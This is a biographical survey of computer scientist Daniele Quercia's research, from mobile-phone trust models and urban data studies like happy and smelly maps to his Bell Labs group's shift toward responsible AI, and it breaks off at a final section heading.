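# Daniele Quercia: a career from urban computing to responsible AI

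## Training in London and a first post at MIT, to 2010

Daniele Quercia is an Italian computer scientist who became known for using online data to measure how city streets look, sound and feel. He later led research on responsible AI at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecommunications company's research arm, in Cambridge, England. He has since become a professor at Politecnico di Torino, the technical university in Turin where he took his first degree. The bibliography page *Daniele Quercia* lists at least 201 of his papers from 2002 to 2025.

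Much of that work falls into three fields. Urban informatics is the study of cities through digital data such as phone records, transit cards, photographs and social media posts. Computational social science is research that answers questions about society by analysing large digital datasets. Responsible AI is research and practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable, safe and respectful of the people they affect. His doctorate was about how one mobile phone can determine whether another is trustworthy, a topic outside all three fields.

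| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 to November 2003 | Politecnico di Torino | Master of Science, computer engineering |
| December 2005 to April 2009 | University College London | PhD, computer science |
| February 2009 to January 2010 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Postdoctoral associate |
| After MIT | University of Cambridge | Horizon senior researcher |
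| After Cambridge | Yahoo Labs, Barcelona | Research scientist |
| After Yahoo Labs | Nokia Bell Labs, Cambridge | Head of the Social Dynamics team, later Director of Responsible AI |
| Alongside Bell Labs | King's College London | Professor of urban informatics |
| Teaching since 2024/25 | Politecnico di Torino | Full professor |

The exact months come from Quercia's Nokia Bell Labs staff profile, *Daniele Quercia*. The order of the Cambridge and Yahoo posts comes from the speaker's biography for his talk *Urban*. The biography for his keynote *Good city life* lists him as leading the Social Dynamics team at Bell Labs but gives no date. King's College London's *Professor Daniele Quercia* confirms the London chair but doesn't date it. His title of Director of Responsible AI rests on thinner evidence, an undated speaker's biography from IMH Business. Politecnico di Torino lists responsible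 AI as his research topic.

### From Turin to London

Quercia also studied engineering in Karlsruhe, Germany, and at the University of Illinois. His first listed paper, from 2002, is about speech recognition over internet connections. By 2005 he was publishing on electronic tickets for mobile phones and on privacy in systems where devices decide whom to trust. He developed the second subject into his doctorate.

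Microsoft Research sponsored Quercia's thesis, which was nominated for the British Computer Society's prize for the best British dissertation in computer science. While working on it, he took technology electives from the MBA programme at London Business School and did internships in Barcelona and Tokyo. He wrote the main papers with Stephen Hailes and Licia Capra, both of the computer science department at University College London.

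### Which stranger's phone to trust

By the mid-2000s, a phone with Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, could pass a song or photograph to another phone in the same café or train carriage. This saved the price of a download over the mobile network, but it also meant accepting files from strangers. A website such as eBay can collect its users' ratings in one place and calculate a reputation for each seller. However, Quercia, Hailes and Capra (2008) pointed out in *MobiRate* that a phone holds only a tiny part of the ratings in circulation. Earlier designs for phone-to-phone trading had got round this by making every phone connect to a central server.

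Owners also had a reason to cheat. In *Sharing with free-riders*, a poster from about 2006 that Microsoft's website dates to 2016, the three researchers described an enthusiast who changes a few lines of code so that a phone uses other people's connections and software without offering anything back, then posts the instructions online. If enough people follow them, sharing collapses. The researchers proposed that each honest user run a trust model, software on the phone that tracks which devices share. Cooperating phones would then team up and shut out the free-riders.

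In his thesis, *Trust models for mobile content-sharing applications* (2009), Quercia argued that existing trust models did not suit phones. They had no formal way to handle ratings finer than good or bad. They could not rely on recommendations stored on other devices, and they were poor at combining those recommendations into a prediction. They could carry trust from one kind of content to another only if every phone used the same set of categories.

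That last gap matters as soon as two phones meet, because the first has no record of the second. Quercia and his co-authors preferred to base the starting score on the owner's experience in similar situations, rather than give every stranger the same score or ask other phones. Someone whose software has proved sound, for example, may also be trustworthy when sharing bandwidth. Their method finds similar categories using singular value decomposition, a linear algebra technique that reduces a large table of numbers to a few underlying patterns. Two categories count as similar if their ratings follow the same patterns, so nobody has to draw up a shared scheme of categories. On ratings from a hostel-booking website, the method's starting scores were closer to the real ratings than a fixed score was. The full paper, *TRULLO* (2007), added a simulated antiques market and a version that ran on a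 mobile phone.

### B-Trust: learning from each exchange

After the phone's first exchange, *B-Trust* (Quercia, Hailes and Capra, 2006) uses the evidence from it. Existing systems marked each exchange as good or bad and adjusted the score with a hand-crafted formula. *B-Trust* replaced the formula with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence, and let the phone grade each exchange on a scale with any number of levels.

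A simple example illustrates the principle, using numbers that are not from the paper, whose model is more general. Suppose phone A treats phone B as either reliable or unreliable and starts with a trust of 0.5, meaning even odds that B is reliable. A grades each file on four levels and estimates how often each kind of phone earns each grade. If *t* is A's trust before the exchange, *p* the chance that a reliable phone earns the observed grade and *q* the chance that an unreliable one does, Bayes' rule gives the new trust as *pt* / (*pt* + *q*(1 − *t*)).

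| Grade of the file | Chance if B is reliable (*p*) | Chance if B is unreliable (*q*) | A's trust after one such file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5% | 40% | 0.11 |
| Poor | 10% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Fair | 25% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Good | 60% | 10% | 0.86 |

One good file raises A's trust from 0.5 to 0.86. If the next file is bad, the same rule lowers it to 0.43, a little below where it began. The table also shows why the number of levels matters. With only two grades, "fair" and "good" would merge, and either file would leave A's trust at 0.74. A would then overrate a phone that sends fair files and underrate one that sends good files.

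B-Trust includes a module that weighs risk as well as trust before the phone accepts a file, since a corrupted program can do more damage than a corrupted song. The phone lists its possible actions, gives each a value that reflects what could go wrong, and picks the one with the highest value. To continue the illustration, suppose a good sound file gains 10 points and a harmful one loses 20. Accepting a file then gains about 5.7 points on average at a trust of 0.86, and loses about 7 at 0.43. Older systems compared trust with a fixed threshold, regardless of the risk.

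Quercia and colleagues tested the updating on a related task, in which a phone sends internet packets through its neighbours and must choose which neighbour to use. Phones that chose with B-Trust got more packets through than phones that chose at random, and moving from two grades to four improved the result further. Of the total effect on successful traffic, the researchers attributed 68% to using the trust model at all, 16% to the finer scale and 16% to the combination of the two. Random choice is a weak baseline, so the comparison between two grades and four is better evidence for the method itself.

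### MobiRate: keeping the record straight

MobiRate stores the ratings a phone has received on that phone, which can show them to phones it has not encountered before. The phone's owner has an incentive to improve these ratings. MobiRate does not prevent the owner from changing them, but it makes changes detectable.

The method uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and changing the data produces a different string. Each phone keeps its ratings in a numbered table, and the hash for each entry is also computed from the hash of the entry before it. In the paper's notation, *h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *H*(*e*ₖ)), where *H* is the hash function, *e*ₖ is the entry, *s*ₖ is its sequence number, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. Altering an old rating therefore changes every hash after it.

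When A has received a file from B and rated it, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A writes the rating into its own table and sends B a signed statement of the entry's number and hash.
2. B checks the signature, copies the rating into its own table and returns a signed statement of its own. Each phone now holds proof that the other stored the rating.
3. A and B pass these proofs on to other phones, which act as witnesses. A good witness for B has met B before and shares its owner's interests, so it will probably meet B again and want something from it.
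4. Before dealing with B, a witness audits it. If the witness holds B's signed statements for entries 10 and 14, it asks for entries 10 to 14 and the hash of entry 9, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the two statements.

If B has altered entry 12, the recomputed hash for entry 14 no longer matches the one that B signed earlier. The witness then marks B as "exposed" and passes on the evidence. A phone that refuses to answer gets the milder label "suspected". So does a phone that never acknowledged a rating, but only after a witness has offered it the rating again, because the phone may have moved out of range the first time.

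A cannot rate an exchange that never took place, because every rating needs a statement signed by B that B delivered something. A can still rate a real delivery unfairly. MobiRate protects ratings once A has given them, but leaves it to other methods to deal with dishonest raters. It also assumes that each phone has one fixed identity. To counter Sybil attacks, in which people create many false identities that praise one another, the researchers relied on a separate algorithm from 2007 that gives more weight to well-connected recommenders.

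Quercia and colleagues had no real file-sharing service to test, so they built a simulation on records from MIT's Reality Mining project, which had followed 96 people and their phones for nine months and noted who knew whom. They gave each person two interests out of ten, with more overlap between friends than between strangers, and let two people trade when they came into range and shared an interest. Then they made a growing share of the phones malicious and counted how often forged ratings led an honest phone to deal with a malicious one.

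Without protection, the count rose in step with the share of malicious phones. It fell sharply when phones could filter out every false recommendation, an ideal that no real filter reaches. MobiRate did better still, because a perfect filter is no help to a phone that has no genuine recommendations to go on. With MobiRate the count stayed negligible until 80% of the phones were malicious. (The paper's conclusion puts the limit at 90%, but 80% is the figure in the results.)

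I would not apply either number to a city street. The scheme needs people who meet repeatedly, and 96 participants in one university's project probably do so far more often than passers-by. The researchers were aware of the issue and were already studying how roughly a million underground passengers came near one another. They calculated from published timings that a Nokia 6600, a phone of the period, would need 1.1 seconds to commit to a rating with the faster of two signature methods and 4.4 seconds with the slower. The scheme would need at most about 106 kilobytes of storage.

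### From phones to their owners

People regularly pass the same strangers on the way to work, and a phone can log those meetings. Quercia had already used such logs for security in MobiRate, to help choose witnesses. Quercia and Capra (2009) then used them for a social purpose in FriendSensing, which suggests people whom a user of a social network may already know.

The phone uses Bluetooth to record which other phones come near it. FriendSensing then processes the record with two kinds of algorithm. Some are based on theories of geographical proximity, in which people who are often close together are more likely to know each other. Others use link prediction, which estimates missing ties in a network from existing ones. The user gets a personal list of likely acquaintances. As with MobiRate, Quercia and Capra tested the lists against real data on people's movements and friendships, but they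 were now predicting whether two people knew each other rather than whether a device would behave well.

### A year in a planning department

Quercia moved to MIT in February 2009, two months before the end date his profile gives for his doctorate, and stayed until January 2010. He was a postdoctoral associate in urban informatics at the Department of Urban Studies and Planning, an unusual department for someone whose thesis was on security protocols. His later biographies describe his work there as research on social networks in a city context.

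Quercia was still working on his older interests in 2010, when his papers included another on Sybil attacks against mobile users and two on using social networks to identify the stakeholders in a software project. The paper from that year closest to his new field is *Recommending Social Events from Mobile Phone Location Data*, which he wrote with Neal Lathia, Francesco Calabrese, Giusy Di Lorenzo and Jon Crowcroft and which appeared at a data-mining conference in Sydney that December. It used the locations of phones to recommend events to attend, whereas FriendSensing had used records of which phones were near each other, regardless of where they were.

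## Measuring cities from online data at Cambridge, Yahoo Labs and Bell Labs, 2010 to 2020

After MIT, Quercia became a Horizon senior researcher at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory. He was there by October 2011, when he gave the talk *Our Twitter Profiles, Our Selves* (2011). By November 2013, when he gave the talk *Urban Technologies* (2013), he was a research scientist at Yahoo Labs in Barcelona. He then returned to Cambridge to join Nokia Bell Labs. He was in its Social Dynamics team in January 2016, according to *Can Changing Your Route Change Your Experience Of A City?* (2016), a page from the American radio station WFAE, and led the team in March 2017, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Data Science for Good City Life* (2017).

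The page on his urban informatics chair at King's College London links him to the Centre for Urban Science and Progress, a joint venture with New York University that applies data science to London's problems. By 2019 his papers listed the centre as his second affiliation.

His main collaborator at Cambridge was the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft, who co-wrote both Twitter studies described below. At Yahoo he worked with Luca Maria Aiello, a colleague in the Barcelona lab, and Rossano Schifanella, a visitor from the University of Turin. The three designed walking routes and mapped smells. Aiello later moved to Bell Labs too, and Schifanella continued to work with them from Turin.

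### Personality from three numbers

In *Our Twitter Profiles, Our Selves*, Quercia, Kosinski and colleagues (2011) tried to predict Twitter users' personalities from three counts alone: how many accounts they followed, how many followers they had, and how many people had put them on a reading list. Profiles showed these counts even when users hid their tweets.

The personality scores came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. More than five million people had used it, and about 40% agreed to share their results. The researchers found 335 who had also linked a Twitter account. Each had a score from 1 to 5 on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers trained a model on some of these users and tested it on the others, repeating this until every user had been in a test group.

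On a 1-to-5 scale, the model's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, ranged from 0.69 points for openness to 0.88 for extraversion. The researchers called this accurate, pointing out that the winners of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings on the same scale, had an error of 0.86.

That comparison proves little. If most people score near the middle of a scale, guessing the average for everyone also gives a small error, and the paper doesn't report how large that error would be. None of the three counts had a correlation stronger than 0.19 with any trait, which in a straight-line relationship accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people.

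The study invites a privacy objection, which Quercia and colleagues raised themselves. The 335 users had agreed to share their test results, but the method was meant to work on people who had given no consent and had even hidden their tweets. The researchers argued that people decide what to share by guessing who will see it and what those viewers will learn, and that unexpected inferences make those guesses wrong. Their example was Please Rob Me, a website that republished people's location posts to show that they were away from home. They called for a rethink of privacy protection, though they also listed marketing among the possible uses of their results.

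### The mood of a neighbourhood

Quercia next moved from studying individuals to studying places. The British and French governments had announced plans to measure well-being as well as economic output, but surveys were expensive and infrequent. In *Tracking “Gross Community Happiness” from Tweets*, Quercia, Ellis and colleagues (2012) tested whether tweets could help.

They started with about 250,000 followers of three London news outlets. Only 1,323 of these named a London neighbourhood as their home, and 573 remained after the researchers removed accounts that were probably spam. They counted the positive and negative words in each person's tweets and calculated a score:

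*S* = (*p* − μₚ) / σₚ − (*n* − μₙ) / σₙ

Here *p* and *n* are the shares of positive and negative words in one person's tweets. μ is the average share across all users, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely users differ. Someone whose tweets are more positive and less negative than average scores above zero. The researchers averaged the scores in each neighbourhood and compared the results with the government's index of deprivation, which combines income, employment, education, health, crime, housing and environment.

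Less deprived neighbourhoods had more positive tweets, with a correlation of about 0.35. A second method of scoring tweets, trained on tweets with smiling or frowning faces, gave 0.365. Correlations of this size account for about an eighth of the variation between neighbourhoods. The study compared tweets with deprivation and did not ask residents how happy they were.

In his talk *Urban*, Quercia described a companion study of 76 million rail journeys in London. People from deprived areas travelled to both deprived and prosperous areas, while people from prosperous areas tended to visit only other prosperous ones. He also described UrbanOpticon, a website that tested which parts of London people could recognise. The areas they found hard to recognise had more crime and poorer housing, but were no worse off in income, education or employment.

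### Votes on street scenes

UrbanOpticon had a sister site, UrbanGems, which supplied the data for Quercia's best-known project. From September 2012, visitors to UrbanGems saw two photographs of London and chose which scene was more beautiful, quieter or happier, or answered "Can't Tell". The site worked as a game in which visitors also guessed how many others agreed with them and earned points for good guesses.

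In four months, 3,301 people judged 568 images, some from Google Street View and the rest from Geograph, a collection of photographs by volunteers. The researchers checked whether people were simply voting for better photographs, and found no link between the votes and an image's sharpness or contrast. Beauty was the default question, so the typical image received 171 votes for beauty but only 16 for happiness and 12 for quiet, which means the happiness and quiet scores rest on much less evidence. Beauty and happiness were also correlated, at 0.64.

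In *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014) used these votes to suggest walking routes. They divided central London into 532 square cells, each 200 metres across, and linked each cell to eight others, normally its neighbours. They scored each picture based on the share of votes it had won, and used the pictures in each cell to score it for beauty, quiet and happiness.

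The researchers then converted each score into a likelihood that people would find the place pleasant. For happiness, the formula was *h*³ divided by the largest *h*³ in the city, where *h* is the cell's score. If the happiest cell scored 0.8, it would get a likelihood of 1, and a cell that scored 0.4 would get 0.125. Cubing widens the gap between good and mediocre places but keeps their order.

### Choosing a route

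The method chooses a route in four steps:

1. It lists the shortest routes between the start and the destination, up to a million of them, using an existing procedure called Eppstein's algorithm.
2. It works through the list from the shortest route upwards. For each route it averages the ranks of the cells along the way, where rank 1 is the most pleasant cell in the city.
3. It stops when looking at more routes no longer brings enough improvement. The researchers set this point with the marginal value theorem, a rule for deciding when further searching stops being worth the cost.
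4. It recommends the route with the best average rank so far.

The method does this separately for beauty, quiet and happiness, so the user gets three alternatives to the shortest route.

The following example uses made-up ranks and walking times. Someone wants a happy walk from a station to a gallery.

| Candidate route | Walking time | Happiness ranks of the cells on the way | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
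| Main road | 20 minutes | 410, 380, 450, 300 | 385 |
| Back streets | 21 minutes | 290, 200, 310, 240 | 260 |
| Park | 23 minutes | 120, 60, 150, 90, 130 | 110 |
| Canal | 24 minutes | 160, 140, 130, 150, 120 | 140 |

The average rank improves sharply with the second and third routes. It does not improve with the fourth, so the search stops and recommends the park route, which adds three minutes to the shortest walk. A real search works the same way but covers far more routes (about 700 in the Boston test). Because it starts with the shortest routes, the search does not require weighing minutes against happiness directly.

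Quercia and colleagues tested the method on 190 trips between 20 London landmarks. The beautiful routes scored 30% higher for beauty than the shortest ones, the happy routes 30% higher for happiness, and the quiet routes 26% higher for quiet. The recommended routes were 12% longer on average. The researchers estimated that this added about seven and a half minutes, although their own figure of 2.5 minutes per cell gives a little over six. The increase was proportionally larger on short trips, with pleasant routes about 40% longer for destinations one kilometre away.

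The gains in pleasantness are weak evidence because the method chose routes using the same votes that produced the scores. The researchers acknowledged that any working method should show such gains. They had also tried five formulas for converting votes into likelihoods and reported only the cubic one, which gave the largest improvements. The better test was whether people agreed with the recommendations.

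### What people in London and Boston thought

Thirty people in London compared routes from Euston Square to Tate Modern, an art gallery across the Thames, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each one. They rated how well each route would work for cheering up a friend, escaping the crowds, and showing the city to a visitor who loved beautiful things. The scale evidently ran from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

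The shortest route did worst overall, with median ratings from 1 to 2. The happy route did best across the three situations, with ratings as high as 3. The quiet route got a 3 for escaping the crowds, while the shortest got a 1. Participants disliked the shortest route's stretch along Kingsway, a road full of traffic. They disagreed about places that were charming but crowded, such as Charlotte Street. Several said that a street could be lovely at the weekend and unpleasant on a working day, but the method gives each street the same score at all times.

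Few cities had thousands of votes on their street scenes, so the researchers also looked for a substitute in Flickr, a photo-sharing website. According to Good City Life's *Happy Maps*, the project's own page, people are more likely to photograph historic buildings and pleasant streets than main roads full of cars. Using the London votes, the researchers fitted this formula:

beauty = 0.37 + 0.03 log(*d*) + 0.20*f*ₚ − 0.21*f*ₙ

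In the formula, *d* is the number of photographs in a cell, and *f*ₚ and *f*ₙ measure how common positive and negative emotional words are in the photographs' tags. It accounted for 31% of the variation in the beauty votes. The London participants gave a route based on the formula a neutral score of 2.

The Flickr-based method did better in Boston, where 54 people compared its route from Back Bay Station to South Station with the shortest one. They gave the Flickr route a 3 and the shortest a 1, and those under 30 gave the Flickr route a 4. However, the researchers had picked the route with the largest predicted gain in beauty, which favoured the method. Each city's test also covered only one trip, and people judged the routes on a web page. Quercia and colleagues acknowledged that looking at a route is different from being there, and planned to test a mobile app on real walks.

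### A talk and a patent

In November 2014 Quercia presented the project at a TED event in Berlin. The video, Quercia's *Happy maps* (2014), has had about 2.9 million views on TED's website. He began with a story about cycling to work, which The Psychologist's *Happy maps* (2015) retold. His phone had always sent him along a busy road. One day he took a detour that added only a minute or two and found a beautiful, quiet street. He told the audience that engineers like himself had focused too much on efficiency.

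Yahoo had already applied for a patent on the method in May 2014, six months before the talk. The application, published as Aiello, Quercia and Schifanella (2015), in *System and method for recommending pleasant routes*, covers much the same procedure as the paper and suggests using it in Yahoo's maps and travel services. It also has Flickr formulas for quiet and happiness, and the one for happiness is odd:

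happiness = 0.46 + 0.01 log(*d*) − 0.35*f*ₚ + 0.10*f*ₙ

The formula lowers a place's happiness score for positive words in photo tags and raises it for negative ones. This may be partly because there were few happiness votes. The formula is a poor basis for recommending happy walks in a city without votes of its own.

Quercia's Nokia Bell Labs profile dates the patent grant to August 2016, after he had left Yahoo. The application's first claim covered any method that scored places for pleasantness and chose the best-scoring route between two addresses. The granted version, reproduced in RPX's *System and method for recommending pleasant routes*, is narrower because it also requires dividing the area into cells of walkable size. A second patent on recommending walking routes, with N. Barbieri, followed in October 2017.

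### Mapping smells

One of the London participants had complained that Southampton Row was smelly, which a method based on photographs could not detect. In *Smelly Maps*, Quercia, Schifanella and colleagues (2015) looked for mentions of smells in what people wrote. Co-author Kate McLean, an artist and researcher, had led "smellwalks" in which residents of several cities noted what they smelled. From these notes and earlier research, the team compiled a dictionary of 285 smell words. They searched for these words in Flickr, Instagram and Twitter posts from London and Barcelona, and sorted the words into ten categories, such as food, nature, waste and traffic emissions.

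To check whether words on Flickr reflect the air in the street, the team compared their maps with estimates of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic. Streets with more emission words had more nitrogen dioxide, with correlations of 0.47 in London and 0.29 in Barcelona, and streets with more nature words had less. This supports the maps for traffic and greenery. The paper's summary also lists industry and cleaning among the categories that correlated with air quality. But pollution figures can't confirm the maps of food smells. The researchers suspected that the metro category appeared only because photographers like London's underground stations.

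### From streets to shopping baskets

At Bell Labs, Quercia, Aiello and Miriam Redi formed an early version of the Social Dynamics team. Their slides, *Sensory Mapping*, contrasted the efficient "smart city" with what they called a good city life. The team kept working on cities and health for the rest of the decade before turning to responsible AI.

*Large-scale and high-resolution analysis of food purchases and health outcomes* (Aiello, Schifanella and colleagues, 2019) studied food in London using purchases instead of social media posts. It drew on a year of loyalty-card records from 1.6 million customers of the supermarket chain Tesco, and on data about 1.1 billion items prescribed by London's family doctors. Quercia set the hypotheses and research questions, Aiello and Schifanella did the analysis, and Lucia Del Prete of Tesco Labs worked on the food data.

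The researchers divided London into 937 areas with about 8,000 residents each. For each area they calculated the nutrients in the average product its residents bought, and the number of prescriptions per resident for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes. They also measured how evenly the calories were spread across nutrients, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the share of calories from nutrient *i*. The value is low when most calories come from one or two nutrients and rises as the mix becomes more even.

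Areas where people bought more varied nutrients had fewer prescriptions for all three conditions, while areas where people bought more calories had more. Nutrients, income, education, age and sex together accounted for about 60% of the variation in diabetes prescriptions between areas, but less than 40% for each of the other two conditions.

According to the paper's summary, a model could also identify healthy and unhealthy areas with up to 91% accuracy. That figure is for diabetes, and the model only had to distinguish the quarter of areas with the most prescriptions from the quarter with the fewest. When the researchers added a group from the middle, accuracy fell to 68%, against 33% for guessing. In the easier test, age, sex, income and education alone gave 79% accuracy.

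### What an area's average hides

An area's average can't show which residents eat what. In the following made-up example, each area has 100 residents, and everyone buys the same number of items.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with diabetes | 20 | 10 |
| Sugar per item, residents with diabetes | 8 g | 5.5 g |
| Sugar per item, other residents | 13 g | 10.5 g |
| Sugar per item, whole area | 12 g | 10 g |

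Residents of Area A buy more sugar and have more diabetes than those of the other area. But in both areas, people with diabetes buy less sugar than their neighbours, perhaps on a doctor's advice. Someone who saw only the area averages might wrongly conclude that the residents with diabetes bought more of the sugar.

Aiello and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reconstruct individual diets and that their results did not establish causes. But in a post for general readers, *What can we learn from billions of food purchases*, Quercia wrote that some poorer areas are healthy "because of what their residents eat", a causal claim the study can't support.

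The paper also does not settle how much income matters. It states in its discussion that income was not a significant predictor, but income had a small, statistically significant effect in its analysis of diabetes and individual nutrients. If low income leads people to buy cheaper, less healthy food, an analysis that includes food purchases will attribute part of income's effect to diet.

### Who is missing from the data

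All these projects used data from people who had chosen to play a voting game, use a social network or join a loyalty scheme. These people may differ from the rest of the city's residents.

Quercia and colleagues admitted that their Twitter study of London gave some citizens' happiness more weight than others'. They cited figures showing that 63% of Twitter users were under 35 and that most American users had comfortable incomes. They expected the problem to shrink as more people joined Twitter. On UrbanGems, 29% of voters connected from outside the UK. Only 515 of the 3,301 voters gave personal details. Their ethnic mix matched the census, but two-thirds were men, and nobody knows whether the other voters were similar.

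*Smelly Maps* defended the use of social media data by comparing it with smellwalks. Smellwalks involve few people, who may behave differently when they know researchers are studying them, while online posts come from many more people, who write them for their own reasons. Using posts addresses the change in behaviour better than the limited sample, since even a perfect random sample of Flickr users represents only Flickr users. A follow-up, *The Emotional and Chromatic Layers of Urban Smells* (2016), found that areas outside the city centre tended to have bland smells, but a shortage of posts from those areas could produce the same result.

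The food researchers tested their data most thoroughly. When they published it, Aiello, Quercia and colleagues (2020), in *Tesco Grocery 1.0, a large-scale dataset of grocery purchases in London*, stated that the cardholders did not represent the population. Tesco had more shops in north London, and the records left out restaurants, other supermarkets and online orders. (The 2020 paper also counts about 420 million items, where the 2019 paper has 1.6 billion for the same year and number of customers.)

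The researchers divided the number of customers in each area by the number of residents to show where the data were thin. Across the best-covered 80% of areas, the correlation between customers and residents was only 0.38 for the smallest areas and 0.58 for larger ones. In the best-covered tenth, it rose to between 0.75 and 0.84. Predictions of diabetes were less accurate where coverage was low, so they published the coverage figures and advised users to filter out the areas with the lowest coverage. Filtering can't correct for who holds a card, because an area with thousands of Tesco customers may still have many residents who shop only at street markets or cheaper chains.

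## How his Bell Labs group turned to responsible AI, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 the Social Dynamics team was still publishing on cities and health, and it also studied offices. Quercia and his colleagues built tools for online meetings and studied what they could learn about a meeting's success from speech and body movement. In 2023, at least half of his papers were about responsible AI.

### When the subject changed

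The titles of his papers, listed on the bibliography page *Daniele Quercia*, show when the change happened. The narrow count below includes a title only if it mentions responsible AI, fairness or FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. The broad count adds titles about AI's risks, incidents, explanations, use of protected attributes such as ethnicity, or effect on workers.

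| Year | Papers listed | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| 2024 | 21 | 7 | 14 |

The jump in 2023 appears under either rule, but it makes the change look more sudden than it was, because papers come out months after the work behind them. For example, the page lists the team's study of workplace monitoring under 2023, but a preprint was online in October 2022, so the turn began in 2022 at the latest.

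His job title changed later. The October 2022 preprint still listed his fields as computational social science and urban informatics. The earliest datable use of "Director of Responsible AI" is in a King's College London seminar notice with a registration deadline of 29 January 2024. The seminar was about cities, with examples from food purchases, photographs of neighbourhoods and tweets during the pandemic. The Responsible AI Summit, an industry conference, used the same title when he spoke there in September 2024. His undated profile at Nokia Bell Labs still lists him as head of Social Dynamics and describes his research as urban informatics.

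Quercia's own reasons for the change are unknown, and the reasons on record are his employer's. In his posts for Nokia, he argues that responsible AI matters but doesn't explain why he took it up. His speaker biographies don't include an explanation either.

### The researchers

Marios Constantinides co-wrote the three main studies described below. He had worked with Quercia on meetings and office life since 2020. Nokia Bell Labs lists him as a senior research scientist with a doctorate from University College London.

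Mohammad Tahaei, also at Bell Labs, led the group's survey of the field, *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), which covered 164 papers from four conferences. Most were about governance, fairness or explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a system produced a result. The researchers recommended more work on privacy, security and human flourishing. They searched for phrases such as "responsible AI", so they will have missed papers that used other terms for the same problems.

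Politecnico di Torino's *QUERCIA, DANIELE* lists the group's 2024 papers on impact assessments, which are documents that set out an AI system's uses, risks, benefits and safeguards. Edyta Bogucka was the first author of these papers, and Sanja Šćepanović co-wrote them. Šćepanović's biography at the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes her as a senior research scientist working on responsible AI and computational social science, with a focus on health. It places her in Bell Labs' "Social and Responsible AI team", so the group may have changed its name as well as its subject.

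Ke Zhou and Quercia had studied online meetings and how Twitter users responded to the pandemic. In 2024, Zhou was first author of a paper on fake news about companies.

### How people judge monitoring at work

The workplace study is the most likely link between the team's older interests and its new one. In *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions*, Constantinides and Quercia (2022) asked what people thought of technologies that track employees' productivity, including an earbud that follows body posture. They cite the team's own research on meetings when discussing such sensors, so they were now asking whether people would accept a kind of monitoring the team had studied. They end by calling responsible AI an emerging field and presenting the study as a contribution to it.

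The researchers started from an analysis of employee-monitoring software by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. They listed 16 technologies, from software that reads work emails to cameras that follow eye movements, and described each in use both at the office and in remote work, which made 32 scenarios. They recruited 131 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

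Participants rated from 1 to 7 how hard each technology would be to adopt and how intrusive and harmful it was. They also chose words such as "fair", "disloyal" or "caring" to describe it. The words represented five dimensions from moral psychology: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

The researchers converted the average ratings into standard scores, as Quercia's study of London tweets had done with emotional words. Each score gives a technology's distance, in standard deviations, from the average for all 16 in the same setting. If the harm ratings for the office average 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a technology rated 4.5 scores −1. That is well below average for harm, even though 4.5 is on the harmful side of the scale's midpoint. The scores therefore show which technologies people disliked more than others, but not whether people found any of them acceptable.

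From participants' explanations, Constantinides and Quercia identified three tests that people seemed to apply, in increasing order of importance:

1. **Can it work with existing tools?** A webcam can record facial expressions, but tracking posture takes several sensors and produces many errors.
2. **Does it suit its purpose without getting in the way?** Participants thought that messages in a work chat were a reasonable measure of productivity and that eye movements in online meetings were not.
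3. **Does it avoid harm and respect people's rights?** Tracking facial expressions passed the first two tests but failed this one.

Participants also considered it more harmful to track eye movements and facial expressions outside meetings when people worked remotely, which the researchers attributed to the privacy of the home. They considered tracking work emails less harmful in remote work, where managers have fewer other signs of what people are doing.

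Across the word choices, people tended to approve of tracking completed tasks and work emails, and to disapprove of tracking bodies and faces. This is the paper's clearest result, because some of the others conflict. Its table of overlaps has no scenario that people judged both intrusive and harmful, but the text describes tracking physical movements as both. Audio recording in meetings is rated harmful in one analysis and morally right in another.

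The researchers acknowledged that the participants were American and that all three questions had a negative slant. Managers, who may see monitoring differently from the people they supervise, made up 54% of the participants, but the researchers did not list this as a limitation.

### Nokia's six pillars

Nokia adopted principles for its own AI research during this study or shortly before it. Nokia (2024) dates the principles to 2022, and a republished copy of Nokia's announcement is dated 24 August of that year. Sean Kennedy, head of Bell Labs' AI research lab, wrote the announcement and called the principles the "6 Pillars of Responsible AI".

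| Pillar | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Accessible systems that don't discriminate, with unwanted bias in data and algorithms corrected |
| Reliability, safety and security | Consistent performance, no direct harm and as little indirect harm as possible |
| Privacy | Control for individuals over their data and over decisions made with it |
| Transparency | Results that an ordinary person can understand and an auditor can trace |
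| Sustainability | Support for society and democracy, and lower energy use |
| Accountability | Consultation with everyone affected, and ways to detect, report and correct failures |

Kennedy's reasons in the Nokia announcement were partly commercial. He began with a recruitment system that Amazon had abandoned because it discriminated against women. He wrote that companies that used AI carelessly risked legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and could provoke governments into restrictive rules. The European Union was already preparing its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Kennedy also expected responsible AI to give Nokia a competitive advantage.

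These are Nokia's own statements of what it intended, not a record of what it did. The pillars are also too general to settle hard cases. For instance, to check whether a lending system treats ethnic groups equally, a developer needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the applicants may want to keep private. Nokia's researchers acknowledged this conflict between fairness and privacy in later posts, but the pillars don't specify which takes priority.

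### Quercia's case for acting early

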